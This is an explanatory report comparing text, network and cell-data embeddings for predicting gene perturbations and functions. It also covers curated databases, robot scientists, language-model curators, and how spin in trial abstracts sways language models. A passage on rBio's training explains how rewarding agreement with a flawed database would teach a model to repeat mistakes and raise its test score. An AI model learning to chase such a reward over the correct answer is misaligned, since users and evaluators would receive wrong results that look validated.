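Y is a table of gene activity, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each disturbed gene. G holds the embeddings of the measured genes, P holds those of the disturbed genes, and b is the average activity of each measured gene. The program fits only W, which links the two sets of embeddings. To test a new source, a researcher puts its embeddings into G or P and leaves everything else the same.

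No deep model consistently beat this linear model, or even b alone. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues put scGPT's gene embeddings into the linear model, it predicted as well as or better than scGPT's own predictor, so the embeddings held some useful information. But the approach that consistently predicted best used a P learned from the same type of experiment in a different cell line, which means that data on disturbed cells from one experiment helped more than data on millions of undisturbed cells.

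That makes scGPT and GEARS weak baselines for GenePT. *Systema* similarly found that, on ten datasets, simple averages performed about as well as GEARS, scGPT and a third model. The question remains open because some newer scoring methods favour the large cell models, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, also considers it unresolved. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and did not test GenePT.

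### More than 600 models on larger experiments

Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, tested text and cell models side by side, using over 600 combinations of embedding and predictor. On the Norman data, which include only 105 single-gene experiments, they too found little benefit over simple baselines. They found clear differences in a set of experiments that switched off more than 2,000 genes in each of four cell lines. For the main ranking they used the nearest-neighbour method from the example, so only the embedding varied. The selection below shows how some of the main types of embedding ranked.

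| Place | Embedding | What it is made from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | STRING WaveGC | A network of links between proteins |
| 3 | GenePT, with two sources of descriptions | Text |
| 4 | GenotypeVAE | Curated labels of gene function |
| 11 | STRING Sequence | Protein sequences |
| 12 | DepMap | Measured effects of losing each gene in cancer cells |
| 13 | AIDO.Cell, largest version | Activity of genes in 50 million cells |
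| 14 | scGPT | Activity of genes in 33 million cells |

The top ten all came from text, curated labels or the STRING network. Geneformer ranked below a predictor that always guessed the average. A version of GenePT that used only labels for a protein's molecular function ranked below scGPT, so not every form of text gave an advantage.

Repeated experiments never agree perfectly, so even an ideal predictor has some error. In K562 cells, a leukaemia line, the best embedding closed 77% of the gap between the average's error and that limit. If the average had an error of 5.0 and the limit were 4.0, the embedding's error would be 4.23.

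Text and networks probably do well for the same reason. If a description states that a protein belongs to the ribosome, which builds proteins, a program can predict the effect of losing it from the effects of losing other ribosomal proteins. Cole and colleagues suggest that descriptions are a loose form of network, with the links written in sentences. They conclude that network data are the best single source, but the comparison doesn't fully separate data from text, because STRING takes some of its links from text mining.

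The experiments may also have favoured text, because they switched off essential genes, and biologists have presumably written a good deal about most of these. The advantage did not carry over to new drugs, where no embedding convincingly beat the simple baselines at predicting the size of each gene's response.

The sources also held different information, since a model that combined all the embeddings beat the best single one in every cell line. In two of the four, it reached the estimated limit set by experimental error. ScGenePT combines fewer sources, adding knowledge from the literature to a model of gene activity. VBData, a Chinese health-industry site, quotes Istrate, a ScGenePT author, as saying that this prior knowledge might improve performance.

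### Predicting what a gene does

Text has also predicted gene properties well, though not all of them. In *Does your model understand genes?*, Kan-Tor, Danziger and colleagues (2024) collected 312 properties from curated databases and gave embeddings from eleven models to simple linear predictors. One property was whether a gene makes a transcription factor (a protein that controls other genes), which CREM does but KEAP1 doesn't.

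Text models were best at predicting how genes are regulated and properties of the genes themselves, such as whether a gene's effect depends on its number of copies. Models trained on gene activity were best at predicting where in the body a gene is active, which is close to what their training data measures. Models trained on protein sequences were best at predicting protein properties.

A bag-of-words model, which counts how often each of 1,024 words occurs in a gene's description and ignores their order, came close to the large language models on most tasks. A seven-billion-parameter text model did about as well as much smaller ones. So the text models' success had little to do with their size or with any deep understanding of biology, because the words in the descriptions already contained much of the information the predictor needed.

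*Guidance for high-quality functional gene embeddings from large language models* found that embeddings were weak when made from a gene's name alone and strong when made from an explicit description of its function. Descriptions written by a language model were nearly as good as expert-curated ones, so knowledge a model gained in training can substitute for a curated database if the model first writes it out.

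*Benchmarking gene embeddings from sequence, expression, network, and text models*, a wider comparison of 38 methods, found that text models performed best overall, with network models close behind despite much smaller training sets. Sequence models were best at predicting how pairs of genes interact. Gene activity data worked well for predicting links with disease, whereas Kan-Tor and colleagues found text better on most of their disease tasks. The two studies may have used quite different lists of disease genes, and the choice of list strongly affects the results.

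### When the text contains the answer

A summary that describes CREM as a transcription factor contains the answer to one of Kan-Tor and colleagues' questions. Removing that sentence would help only partly, because the experts who write summaries and those who label genes often rely on the same papers. Tests based on experiments that disturb genes have less of this problem, because no summary lists the thousands of resulting changes.

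Brechtmann, Bechtler and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings*, tested how much of the advantage came from the choice of answers. Their STRING embedding used the whole network, including links from text mining and curated databases. Their "Omics" embedding used only broad measurements: gene activity across human tissues, the effects of switching off genes in cancer cells, and protein sequences. A third set of features, PoPS, had two versions, one including curated knowledge and one using gene activity alone.

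The embeddings that included literature or curated knowledge generally performed best on six expert-compiled lists of disease genes. The researchers then replaced the lists with results from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people to find variants associated with a trait. These studies test the whole genome, so nobody has to choose genes of interest in advance. The task was to predict how strongly each gene was associated with 22 blood measurements.

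The advantage of literature disappeared. Both versions of PoPS did best, including the one with no curated knowledge, and STRING did no better than Omics. All the embeddings were weak predictors, with none explaining more than a few per cent of the variation. PoPS had tens of thousands of features per gene, compared with 256 for the others, which may explain its lead better than the source of its data does.

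Even in this test, the input contained some of the answers. Brechtmann and colleagues used the STRING network to predict the results of a newer association study of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. STRING linked two genes, TBL2 and GALNT2, partly because a 2008 association study had connected both to the same trait.

Well-known genes also have more text written about them. When the researchers grouped genes by number of publications, STRING generally did worse than Omics on genes with fewer than 50 publications, while Omics did about equally well in every group. A version of STRING without text mining or curated databases had the same weakness, because people had also chosen which proteins to study in many of the experiments it used. An average over all genes can hide this difference. *TxPert*, a more recent model of how cells respond to disturbed genes, comes with a test that scores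 better-known and less-known biology separately.

Another control uses dates. *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* tested text embeddings on 136 gene functions and 141 pathways that a database had added after the text behind the embeddings was published. The embeddings did about as well on these as on older entries. That is good evidence against simple copying, but a database can add a function years after papers first describe it, so the text may still have contained the biology. A stricter test would use the date of the discovery instead of the date of the database entry.

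Brechtmann and colleagues came close to such a test for measurements in their work on epilepsy. They trained a predictor on the Omics embedding and a 2017 list of epilepsy genes, then looked up the five highest-ranked genes not on the list. Papers had linked all five genes to epilepsy, four of them after 2017. Five genes is a small sample. A model with access to those later papers could have got the same result by looking up the genes in them.

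Data models can be at a disadvantage too. If each embedding comes with its own predictor, a poor predictor can hide a good embedding, as Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found with scGPT. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) addresses this by feeding GenePT's embeddings into GEARS's predictor and scoring the result with the same measures as other models. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* likewise uses one standard predictor to test embeddings from text, databases and cells. Noise is harder to remove. Cole and colleagues' main dataset had only about seven cells per disturbed gene in each batch, but their estimate of experimental error shows how much room for improvement is left.

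### New types of cell

GenePT gives a gene the same embedding in every type of cell, because the gene's written summary doesn't change with cell type. A model such as scGPT can produce a different embedding for each type from that type's own measurements. This difference should matter most when predicting what a known disturbance will do in an unfamiliar type of cell.

Cole and colleagues trained a model to predict how familiar disturbances affect cell lines for which it had few or no examples. Replacing the embedding that described each gene or drug with an arbitrary label made little difference on most measures. This suggests that the description adds little once the model has seen what a disturbance does in other cells.

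In the Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest, teams predicted how human embryonic stem cells would respond to turning down genes that were not in the training data. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that over 1,200 teams submitted results, and that the models did not yet consistently outperform what they were compared against. The biotechnology company Turbine came 15th with a regression method first described in 1970, according to its *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025). It also came third on a separate leaderboard for generalist models. Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) attributes that result partly to descriptions of each perturbation drawn from outside datasets.

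The 2026 contest was harder because models had to make predictions for types of cell they had never seen (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*). The DNA-sequencing company Illumina won in November and credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a very large collection of measurements (Illumina, 2026). According to the headline of a Chinese report, all top seven entries used real experiments to find their answers (DeepTech深科技, *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案*, 2026).

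This is the strongest recent result in favour of data, but it's not a controlled comparison, because the winner had a collection that few other teams could match and a team can use text and experiments together. An ablation of a winning entry would show what text added.

In December 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners reported a larger improvement in models trained on cell data. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) used more than 564 million cell profiles to train a model to predict how each response differs from the average one. Across 32 tests, the model recovered 49% of the recoverable signal. Predicting the average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model of similarly broad scope recovered 31%.

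CellGemma thus beat the baseline that earlier models had failed to beat. The researchers also used it to look for compounds that make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can attack. Some of the compounds it picked worked in the laboratory and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines. None of the tested compounds had been in its training or evaluation data.

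### Hypotheses written in words

An embedding can improve a prediction without giving a scientist an idea to test. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents ExperiGen, a system that looks for hypotheses in data and writes them in plain language. One agent proposes a hypothesis from a summary of a dataset, and a second tests it statistically. For example, the first agent might propose that longer counterarguments are more persuasive. Longer arguments also tend to cite more sources, so the next test would check whether length still matters among arguments that cite similar numbers of sources.

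Checks like this catch errors that a simple measure of accuracy would miss. In speeches from the US Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" is associated with the majority party, but earlier methods had found that it predicts a Republican speaker. That link reverses when the majority changes. Data scientists who reviewed the hypotheses found that fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's were false discoveries, compared with 20% to 25% for earlier methods. ExperiGen's hypotheses also predicted outcomes better, by 7 to 17 percentage points on average across ten tasks.

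The first agent also draws on knowledge from its training, so its hypotheses do not come from data alone. Professors rated 88% of 25 hypotheses as moderately or strongly novel, but they judged novelty from memory, which has the same weakness as it did for Co-Scientist. One could separate the contributions of papers and data by running the same agents with only papers, only data, and both, then testing all the hypotheses on new data.

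### Genetic evidence for drug targets

Choosing a protein for a drug to act on is a more expensive prediction, and human genetics offers evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's theory. For example, people who inherit a broken copy of the PCSK9 gene tend to have low cholesterol. This suggested that a drug blocking the protein would lower cholesterol in other people, and such drugs now exist.

This evidence is hard to compare with the literature because models often use both. *Genetic evidence informs the direction of therapeutic modulation in drug development* describes models that predict whether a drug should increase or reduce a target's activity. The models represent each gene with 425 numbers, including 256 from GenePT's text embeddings and 128 from a protein embedding. The remaining 41 include genetic evidence, but also the number of research antibodies available for the protein, which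 partly measures how much scientists have studied it.

Genetic findings are published in papers, so a target with genetic support soon has support in the literature too. A fair test would sort drug programmes by the evidence available on a fixed date, then compare targets that had genetic support with equally well-studied targets that were supported only by papers.

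## Can curated databases stand in for papers?

In the gene tests above, curated labels and networks of protein links predicted the effect of switching off a gene about as well as written descriptions did. A scientific AI might therefore work from databases and leave reading the papers to curators. It would see much less persuasive writing and fewer details about authors, but it would miss whatever curators don't copy out of each paper, as well as the papers they never reach.

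### Measurements, extracted facts and calculations

*Empowering biological knowledgebases* (Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes repositories, where researchers deposit their own data, from knowledgebases, which collect findings from published papers. The Protein Data Bank, the source of most of AlphaFold's training structures, is a repository. Knowledgebases include Swiss-Prot, which describes proteins; the Gene Ontology, which labels what genes do; Reactome, which describes biological pathways; and ChEMBL, which records how strongly chemical compounds act on their targets. The Materials Project is neither, because it calculates the properties of materials from physics, including energies of the kind A-Lab used to choose its later recipes.

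A knowledgebase is the most likely substitute for papers, because it records what experiments showed and not only what instruments measured. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* that the Gene Ontology held 1,135,364 annotations backed by experiments in July 2025, drawn from more than 185,000 papers, or about six per paper. Wood and colleagues estimate that there are only 100 to 200 full-time professional curators worldwide, although most papers don't have to be curated. By one estimate, at most 2% to 3% of the papers in PubMed are suitable for UniProtKB, the protein collection that includes Swiss-Prot.

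### From a paper to a Gene Ontology entry

Wood and colleagues show an entry about fission yeast. DNA winds around proteins called histones. When the DNA is damaged, a modified form of one histone, H2A, recruits another protein, Crb2, which helps signal the damage.

To record this finding, a curator at PomBase, the database for fission yeast, reads the full paper and identifies the gene, hta1, which codes for the histone. The curator then searches the Gene Ontology's list of about 40,000 terms for the one that fits. Here it is "chromatin-protein adaptor activity", meaning roughly that the protein connects packed DNA to something else. Finally, the curator adds an evidence code for the type of experiment and the paper's PubMed number.

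| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Gene | hta1 |
| Function | Chromatin-protein adaptor activity (GO:0140463) |
| Protein it recruits | Crb2 |
| Evidence code | IMP (inferred from mutant phenotype) |
| Source | PubMed 24806815 |

IMP means that the evidence came from changing the gene and observing what happened to the cell. PomBase has 50 annotations from this one paper. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *GO Annotation File (GAF) 2.2* sets out the standard file format, in which each entry has 17 fields. Twelve are compulsory, including the date and the database that made the annotation.

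Another code, IDA, stands for "inferred from direct assay". The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* gives the example of a study that used fluorescent antibodies to see where in the cell a protein was. Some codes mark functions that curators inferred from related genes, and others mark statements that authors made without showing the experiment. IEA marks annotations that software produced and nobody reviewed individually. A user generally can't trace these to a particular experiment.

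The *Guide to GO Evidence Codes*, on the consortium's wiki, warns against using the codes to measure the quality of an annotation, so an AI system should not treat them as grades with direct assays at the top. A careful study of mutants can be more convincing than a careless direct assay, and the codes don't record how carefully the work was done.

### What the entry drops and what it keeps

The entry for hta1 leaves out the paper's argument, such as why the researchers preferred this explanation to others. It has no place for "may" or "suggests", so a cautious conclusion and a confident one can produce the same line in the file. It also omits any claims about the work's importance and most of the context, such as growth conditions, although curators can add some details, including the type of cell.

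Other omissions are policy. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Introduction to GO annotations* explains that the annotations describe the normal activity of a gene's product, so they exclude the effects of mutants and roles in disease. Curators can mark a gene as NOT having a function, but only if people might expect it to have that function and there is good evidence that it doesn't. They don't use the mark for negative or inconclusive results. A missing entry therefore doesn't mean that a gene lacks the function, and a model that treats blanks as negative examples will learn some false ones. The Gene Ontology also doesn't correct publication bias.

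Curated databases keep some features of the literature. They still reflect which genes scientists chose to study. A PubMed number can be used to look up a paper's authors, journal and citations, so deleting the column of names is not enough to remove them from a database. Many knowledgebases also contain prose. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* (2026) notes that each Swiss-Prot entry includes a summary of the protein's function that an expert has added and evaluated.

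Curated databases also reflect their curators' judgement, which changes over time. Over about three years, the Gene Ontology added 768 terms and removed 4,173. It dropped several terms for binding to modified histones because they didn't explain what the binding was for, so curators had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand.

This kind of revision is also the main advantage of a database over papers. Biologists once thought that STK19 was a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules, and that it took part in cancer-related signalling. They now know that it has no kinase activity and helps to repair DNA. A curator can retire the old database entry, but the old papers remain in the literature. Wood and colleagues write that language models retain such outdated findings because older papers often outweigh the corrections.

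### Adam and the missing yeast genes

The robot scientist Adam made discoveries from structured knowledge years before language models could read papers. Ross King and colleagues built it at Aberystwyth University in Wales to find the genes for "locally orphan" enzymes, which are known to exist in an organism but whose genes nobody has identified. One of these enzymes was 2-aminoadipate transaminase, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam's method.

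1. Adam had a logical model of yeast metabolism, covering about 1,200 genes and 800 small molecules. The model included the reaction but had no gene for the enzyme.
2. Adam looked up the enzyme in KEGG, a database of genes and pathways, and collected the sequences of genes that code for it in other species.
3. It searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. One match was YER152C, a gene with no known function.
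4. From the model, it worked out which nutrients should affect the growth of yeast that lacked YER152C.
5. Its robots grew normal yeast and yeast without the gene, each with and without those nutrients, and measured how cloudy the cultures became.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses of this kind about 13 enzymes. *The Automation of Science* (2009) reports that 12 hypotheses with no previous evidence passed a statistical test. Growth is indirect evidence, so the researchers purified the proteins from three candidate genes for the lysine enzyme and confirmed that all three had the right activity. One of these genes was already known to encode the enzyme, so the protein tests directly confirmed two of the 12 new findings.

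Adam's mistakes came from gaps in its knowledge. Six of the 20 hypotheses already had strong support in published papers, and Adam had treated the enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. The rediscoveries were still a useful check on the method. Adam also concluded that the gene YIL033C codes for the enzyme glutaminase. The gene is known to help regulate metabolism through a kinase, which could explain the same growth pattern, but Adam's model didn't include this kind of regulation. A biologist who had read about the gene would probably have raised this alternative before running the test.

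Adam therefore did not need to read papers itself, but it relied on people who had read many of them. Its model and database summarised decades of research, and the gaps in the model determined which questions Adam could investigate. King and colleagues acknowledged that Adam's discoveries were modest, but noted that they may have settled a 50-year-old puzzle about the lysine enzyme.

### Robot scientists since Adam

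Filling a gap in a metabolic map is easier than predicting what a gene does to the whole cell. In *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*, Bjurström, Gower and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task with Eve, Adam's successor. They suspected that the yeast gene YGR067C controls other genes when the cell switches from consuming glucose to consuming ethanol. They based this on earlier studies and the gene's resemblance to a known regulator.

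The researchers derived predictions from the hypothesis in three ways. The simplest was to list the genes that KEGG connects with respiration, and the other two used simulations of yeast metabolism. Eve then grew yeast with and without the gene YGR067C. While glucose was available, three groups of respiration genes were less active in the yeast without it, which supports the hypothesis. One simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for only about a fifth of genes, and the other for only 2%. Yeast is one of the best-studied organisms in biology, so models built from structured knowledge are likely to do even worse on most other organisms.

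King's group is also building Genesis, a robot scientist meant to improve models with thousands of interacting parts. *Genesis* (Tiukova, Brunnsåker and King, 2024) describes plans for the robot to run 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day, with a database designed for software agents. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* (2025) extends the logical approach to a much larger metabolic network. The method also handles cases in which several enzymes catalyse the same reaction, so removing one gene may have no visible effect.

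### TxGNN and untreated diseases

*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (2024) describes TxGNN, a model that searches for new uses of existing drugs. Its developers trained it on a knowledge graph, a network of known relations between things such as drugs, proteins and diseases. The graph combines decades of research and covers 17,080 diseases, including some with no treatment.

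TxGNN uses a graph neural network to give each drug and disease an embedding that reflects its place in this network. For a disease with no drugs, it transfers what it has learned about treatable diseases. A separate module, the Explainer, shows the chain of links behind a prediction. A simple chain might run from a drug to the protein it blocks, then to a process that needs the protein, and then to a disease in which that process is overactive.

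This is close to Swanson's method, with database links in place of titles. Picking out the good chains was hard for the early programs. To do this, TxGNN learns from known treatments how to rank drugs. In a user test, its explanations did well on accuracy, trust, usefulness and speed. Many of its new predictions also matched drugs that doctors had already prescribed for the disease without official approval for that use. The match makes the predictions plausible, but the doctors may have relied on the same research that went into the graph, and only clinical trials can show whether the drugs work.

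### Why some genes have a thousand labels and others none

Neither Adam nor TxGNN can use a link that nobody has recorded, and the records are very uneven. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* (2025) found that the gene for transforming growth factor beta 1 had more than 1,000 Gene Ontology terms, the gene C6orf62 had two, and 611 protein-coding genes had none.

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that they could predict the number of papers on each human gene from a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties, together with knowledge of related genes in model organisms. The same features predicted when the first paper on a gene appeared, how much funding the gene attracted from the US National Institutes of Health, and whether companies developed drugs against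 disease-linked genes. The amount written about a gene is therefore a poor guide to its medical importance.

Databases can make the imbalance worse. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, observed that researchers tend to follow up genes with many annotations instead of those with the strongest molecular data. Part of the reason is a standard analysis that looks for processes shared by the genes that responded in an experiment. By chance alone, the expected number of responding genes with a given label is

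responding genes × genes with the label / all genes measured.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 genes respond, and 100 of the 10,000 are labeled "DNA repair". By chance, we would expect 200 × 100 / 10,000 = 2 of the labeled genes to respond, so finding ten would suggest that DNA repair is involved. A gene with no labels can't add to the count for any process, no matter how strongly it responds. The researcher then writes about DNA repair, curators add more labels to the DNA repair genes, and the next analysis is even more likely to find them.

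*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) reports that neglected genes often turn up as hits in genome-wide experiments, but that researchers leave them out when they summarise and write up the results. An AI system could recover these hits from the raw data, but not from the paper or the database alone. The imbalance is also not fading by itself. The title of *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (2025) describes the biases as consistently high.

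Biology, as well as habit, helps explain why some genes are neglected. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026) found that neglected genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, less active, and active in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to study with standard methods. Evolution has also conserved them less strictly, and some may matter less to the organism. A database with equal numbers of entries for every gene would therefore not necessarily be more accurate.

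Curators can fill some of the gaps by inference. About 68% of human protein-coding genes have annotations from experiments, and a project described by Aleksander and colleagues has raised coverage to 84% by placing genes on evolutionary trees and inferring their functions from related genes. However, only 47% of human genes have reviewed entries of this kind for all three things the Gene Ontology records: what a gene's product does, where in the cell it does it, and which larger process it contributes to. Coverage also falls quickly outside the vertebrates, averaging 43% of genes in plants and 35% in archaea, a group of single-celled organisms.

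### Language models as curators

With so few curators, it makes sense to have language models do some of the reading. Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GOFlowLLM* on papers about microRNAs, short molecules that silence genes by binding to the messenger RNA that carries the genes' instructions. The Gene Ontology already had a flowchart for curating these papers. At each step, a model with 32 billion parameters answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular kind of test showed that the microRNA acts on its target. It also copies a passage from the paper as evidence.

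The system processed 6,996 papers in 58 hours and proposed 2,538 annotations from 1,785 of them. For comparison, *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (2025) reports that the whole Gene Ontology adds about 4,000 annotations a month from new papers. Expert curators checked the results for 60 papers and found 52 (87%) correct. Accuracy depended on which term the model chose.

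| Term the model chose | Checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gene silencing, mechanism not specified | 8 | 8 |
| Silencing by blocking protein production | 10 | 5 |
| Silencing by destabilising the messenger RNA | 42 | 39 |

Most mistakes came from misreading the results of the test that distinguishes the two specific mechanisms by measuring amounts of RNA. For some papers, the full results of this test were only in a supplementary file, which the system could not open. If the sample is representative, about 240 of the 1,785 papers received a wrong term.

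A model that disagrees with the database can be right, because database entries can be out of date. For 110 papers that curators had annotated before 2022, the model chose the same term as the database for only 25. The curators rechecked ten of the 110 and judged the model right on nine. The Gene Ontology had added a more specific term in late 2021, and nobody had updated the older entries.

With the model's help, curators needed 5 to 10 minutes per paper instead of about 30. They could usually decide from the model's reasoning without opening the paper. But a curator who sees only the passages a model selected is unlikely to notice evidence the model missed.

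Other curation tasks have higher error rates. In *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines and mouse strains in genomics data* (2026), GPT-4o had to identify the mouse strain or cell line used in thousands of published experiments. It was right for 77% of the mouse experiments and 59% of the cell-line experiments. The best 2026 models were not significantly better, probably because many errors came from typing mistakes and inconsistent names in the original records. The human annotations used to judge accuracy were also imperfect. GPT-4o uncovered curators' mistakes in more than 200 experiments, about 2% of the total.

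When the Gene Ontology and other projects tested language models on writing definitions for new terms, some of the definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. A quick check by a junior curator may therefore miss such errors, even though it counts as human review.

### When extracted facts train other models

An error in one experimental annotation can spread to many annotations inferred from it. Wood and colleagues report that 1.2 million experimental annotations support more than a billion inferred ones, an average of over 800 each. The inferred annotations then serve as training data and test answers for AI models.

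In training rBio, a language model that answers questions about cells, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative rewarded answers that agreed with the Gene Ontology. If another language model misread a paper and its incorrect annotation entered the database, a model trained this way would earn a lower reward for the correct answer and learn to repeat the mistake. If its developers also tested it against the Gene Ontology, repeating the mistake would raise its score.

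For now, people usually check what one model extracts before another model uses it. The Gene Ontology requires a trained curator to check every annotation that AI extracts from a paper, and in January 2026 Wood and colleagues knew of no major biological database that added such data without human oversight. Green and colleagues' unreviewed annotations are on a separate website, labeled as extracted by a language model. Developers can use these labels to leave the entries out of training and testing, as long as databases that copy the entries keep the labels.

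In one published study, a deep-learning model assigned functions to 295 uncharacterised enzymes of the bacterium *E. coli*. Specialists later found that about 30% of the predicted functions were already in UniProt, and they clearly refuted another 60% using published papers or biological context. Without that review, a database could have taken in many false functions along with a few new ones.

### What a database can supply for each job

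Databases are good at exposing gaps in knowledge. PomBase has joined its pathway models into one large map of the yeast cell. The map shows steps that must happen but that no known protein carries out, and genes that the cell can live without even though their pathways seem essential. A program could find both kinds of puzzle without reading any prose. How well databases can replace papers varies across the six purposes that reading might serve in research.

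| Job | What a database can supply | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Gaps, such as an enzyme with no known gene | Why a gap matters, and who has tried to fill it |
| Proposing a mechanism | Known links to join into a chain | Explanations that authors suggested but did not test |
| Checking novelty | A match that shows an idea is old | Results that no curator has entered |
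| Choosing experiments | Candidate genes, compounds and targets | Failed and inconclusive attempts |
| Writing protocols | The type of experiment behind a fact | Quantities, timings and equipment |
| Interpreting results | Processes that a set of genes has in common | The conditions under which each fact holds |

Papers lack some of these things too, especially failed attempts and full protocols. Where a paper does have the missing detail, an agent can use the source number in the database entry to find it. The agent could then do most of its searching in the database and read only the few papers that a decision depends on.

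## Does spin in papers mislead AI readers?

An agent that follows a database entry back to the paper gets the missing detail, but it also gets the authors' interpretation of their results, which they have reasons to make favourable. Spin is wording that makes results look stronger or more favourable than the data support. It doesn't have to be deliberate or contain a false statement.

### One trial, two abstracts

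Suppose researchers give 400 people with knee pain either a new drug or a placebo. Their primary outcome, the measure they chose in advance to judge the drug, is pain after 12 weeks. They also record eight secondary outcomes. Two abstracts of this invented trial could report the same numbers like this:

| Part | Plain version | Spun version |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Pain fell by 21 points with the drug and 19 with placebo (difference 2, 95% confidence interval −1.5 to 5.5, p = 0.26). Of eight secondary outcomes, only sleep differed significantly, improving by 6 points with the drug and 3 with placebo (p = 0.03). | Sleep improved significantly, by 6 points with the drug and 3 with placebo (p = 0.03), the clearest effect among eight secondary outcomes. Patients on the drug also had a marked 21-point fall in pain (placebo 19, difference 2, 95% confidence interval −1.5 to 5.5, p = 0.26). |
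| Conclusion | The drug did not relieve pain significantly better than placebo. | The drug is a promising option that improves sleep and relieves pain. |

A p-value of 0.26 means that if the drug did nothing for pain, about a quarter of such trials would still show a difference at least this large. The sleep result is also weak, because with eight independent outcomes and a drug that affects none of them, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A careful reader could work this out from either version, but someone who relied on the spun conclusion would think the drug worked.

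### How often trials are spun

*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) looked for spin in 72 trials published in December 2006, none of which had a statistically significant difference in the primary outcome.

| Part of the paper | Share with spin |
|---|---|
| Title | 18.0% |
| Abstract: results | 37.5% |
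| Abstract: conclusions | 58.3% |
| Main text: results | 29.2% |
| Main text: discussion | 43.1% |
| Main text: conclusions | 50.0% |

These figures apply only to trials that missed their main target, so they don't show that half of all medical papers contain spin. The rate varies between fields. *Evaluation of “Spin” in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports* found spin in 27.3% of 66 such abstracts in cardiology, while *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found it in 78.4% of 51. Some of that gap may come from differences between raters, who have to judge when emphasis becomes misleading.

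Promotional words are easier to count than spin. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023) searched 2.4 million abstracts of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health for 139 promotional adjectives, and found that 133 of them became more common between 1985 and 2020. "Novel" rose from roughly 65 to 590 uses per million words. In *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024) found at least one of the same adjectives in 67.0% of orthopaedic surgery abstracts from 1985 and 92.5% of those from 2020.

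AI has also begun to change the wording of abstracts. A study of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts found that words such as "delves" and "underscores" became much more common after ChatGPT's release, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* (2025).

Promotional words aren't necessarily spin, since a method described as "novel" may well be novel. They may also have little effect on their own. In *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, Millar and Budgell added six promotional phrases to each of several abstracts and asked chiropractic students to rate them. The first 36 students rated the promotional and original versions about the same. The sample is small, but the result suggests that abstracts that mislead readers about whether a treatment worked are a bigger danger than promotional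 words.

### How clinicians and language models rate spun abstracts

Spin does influence experts. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron et al., 2014) describes the SPIIN trial, which used published abstracts of cancer trials that had missed their primary outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract, either with its original spin or rewritten to remove it. On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read a spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial. They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, so some of them may have noticed that something was wrong.

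In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 30 pairs of these abstracts to 22 language models. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some had extra training on medical text. The abstracts called the treatments "treatment A" and "comparator B", so a model couldn't just rely on what it had learned about a drug in training. Each model answered the clinicians' questions about both versions of every abstract.

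On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial after reading the spun version, nearly five times the clinicians' difference. Every model had a larger gap than the clinicians, from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B. Medical training didn't reliably reduce the gap, since the models with the smallest and largest gaps are both medical models.

The models' gap is closer to that of people without medical training. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, Boutron and colleagues had patients and carers read news reports of late-stage drug trials. Readers rated the treatment's benefit at an average of 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without it, a gap of 2.3.

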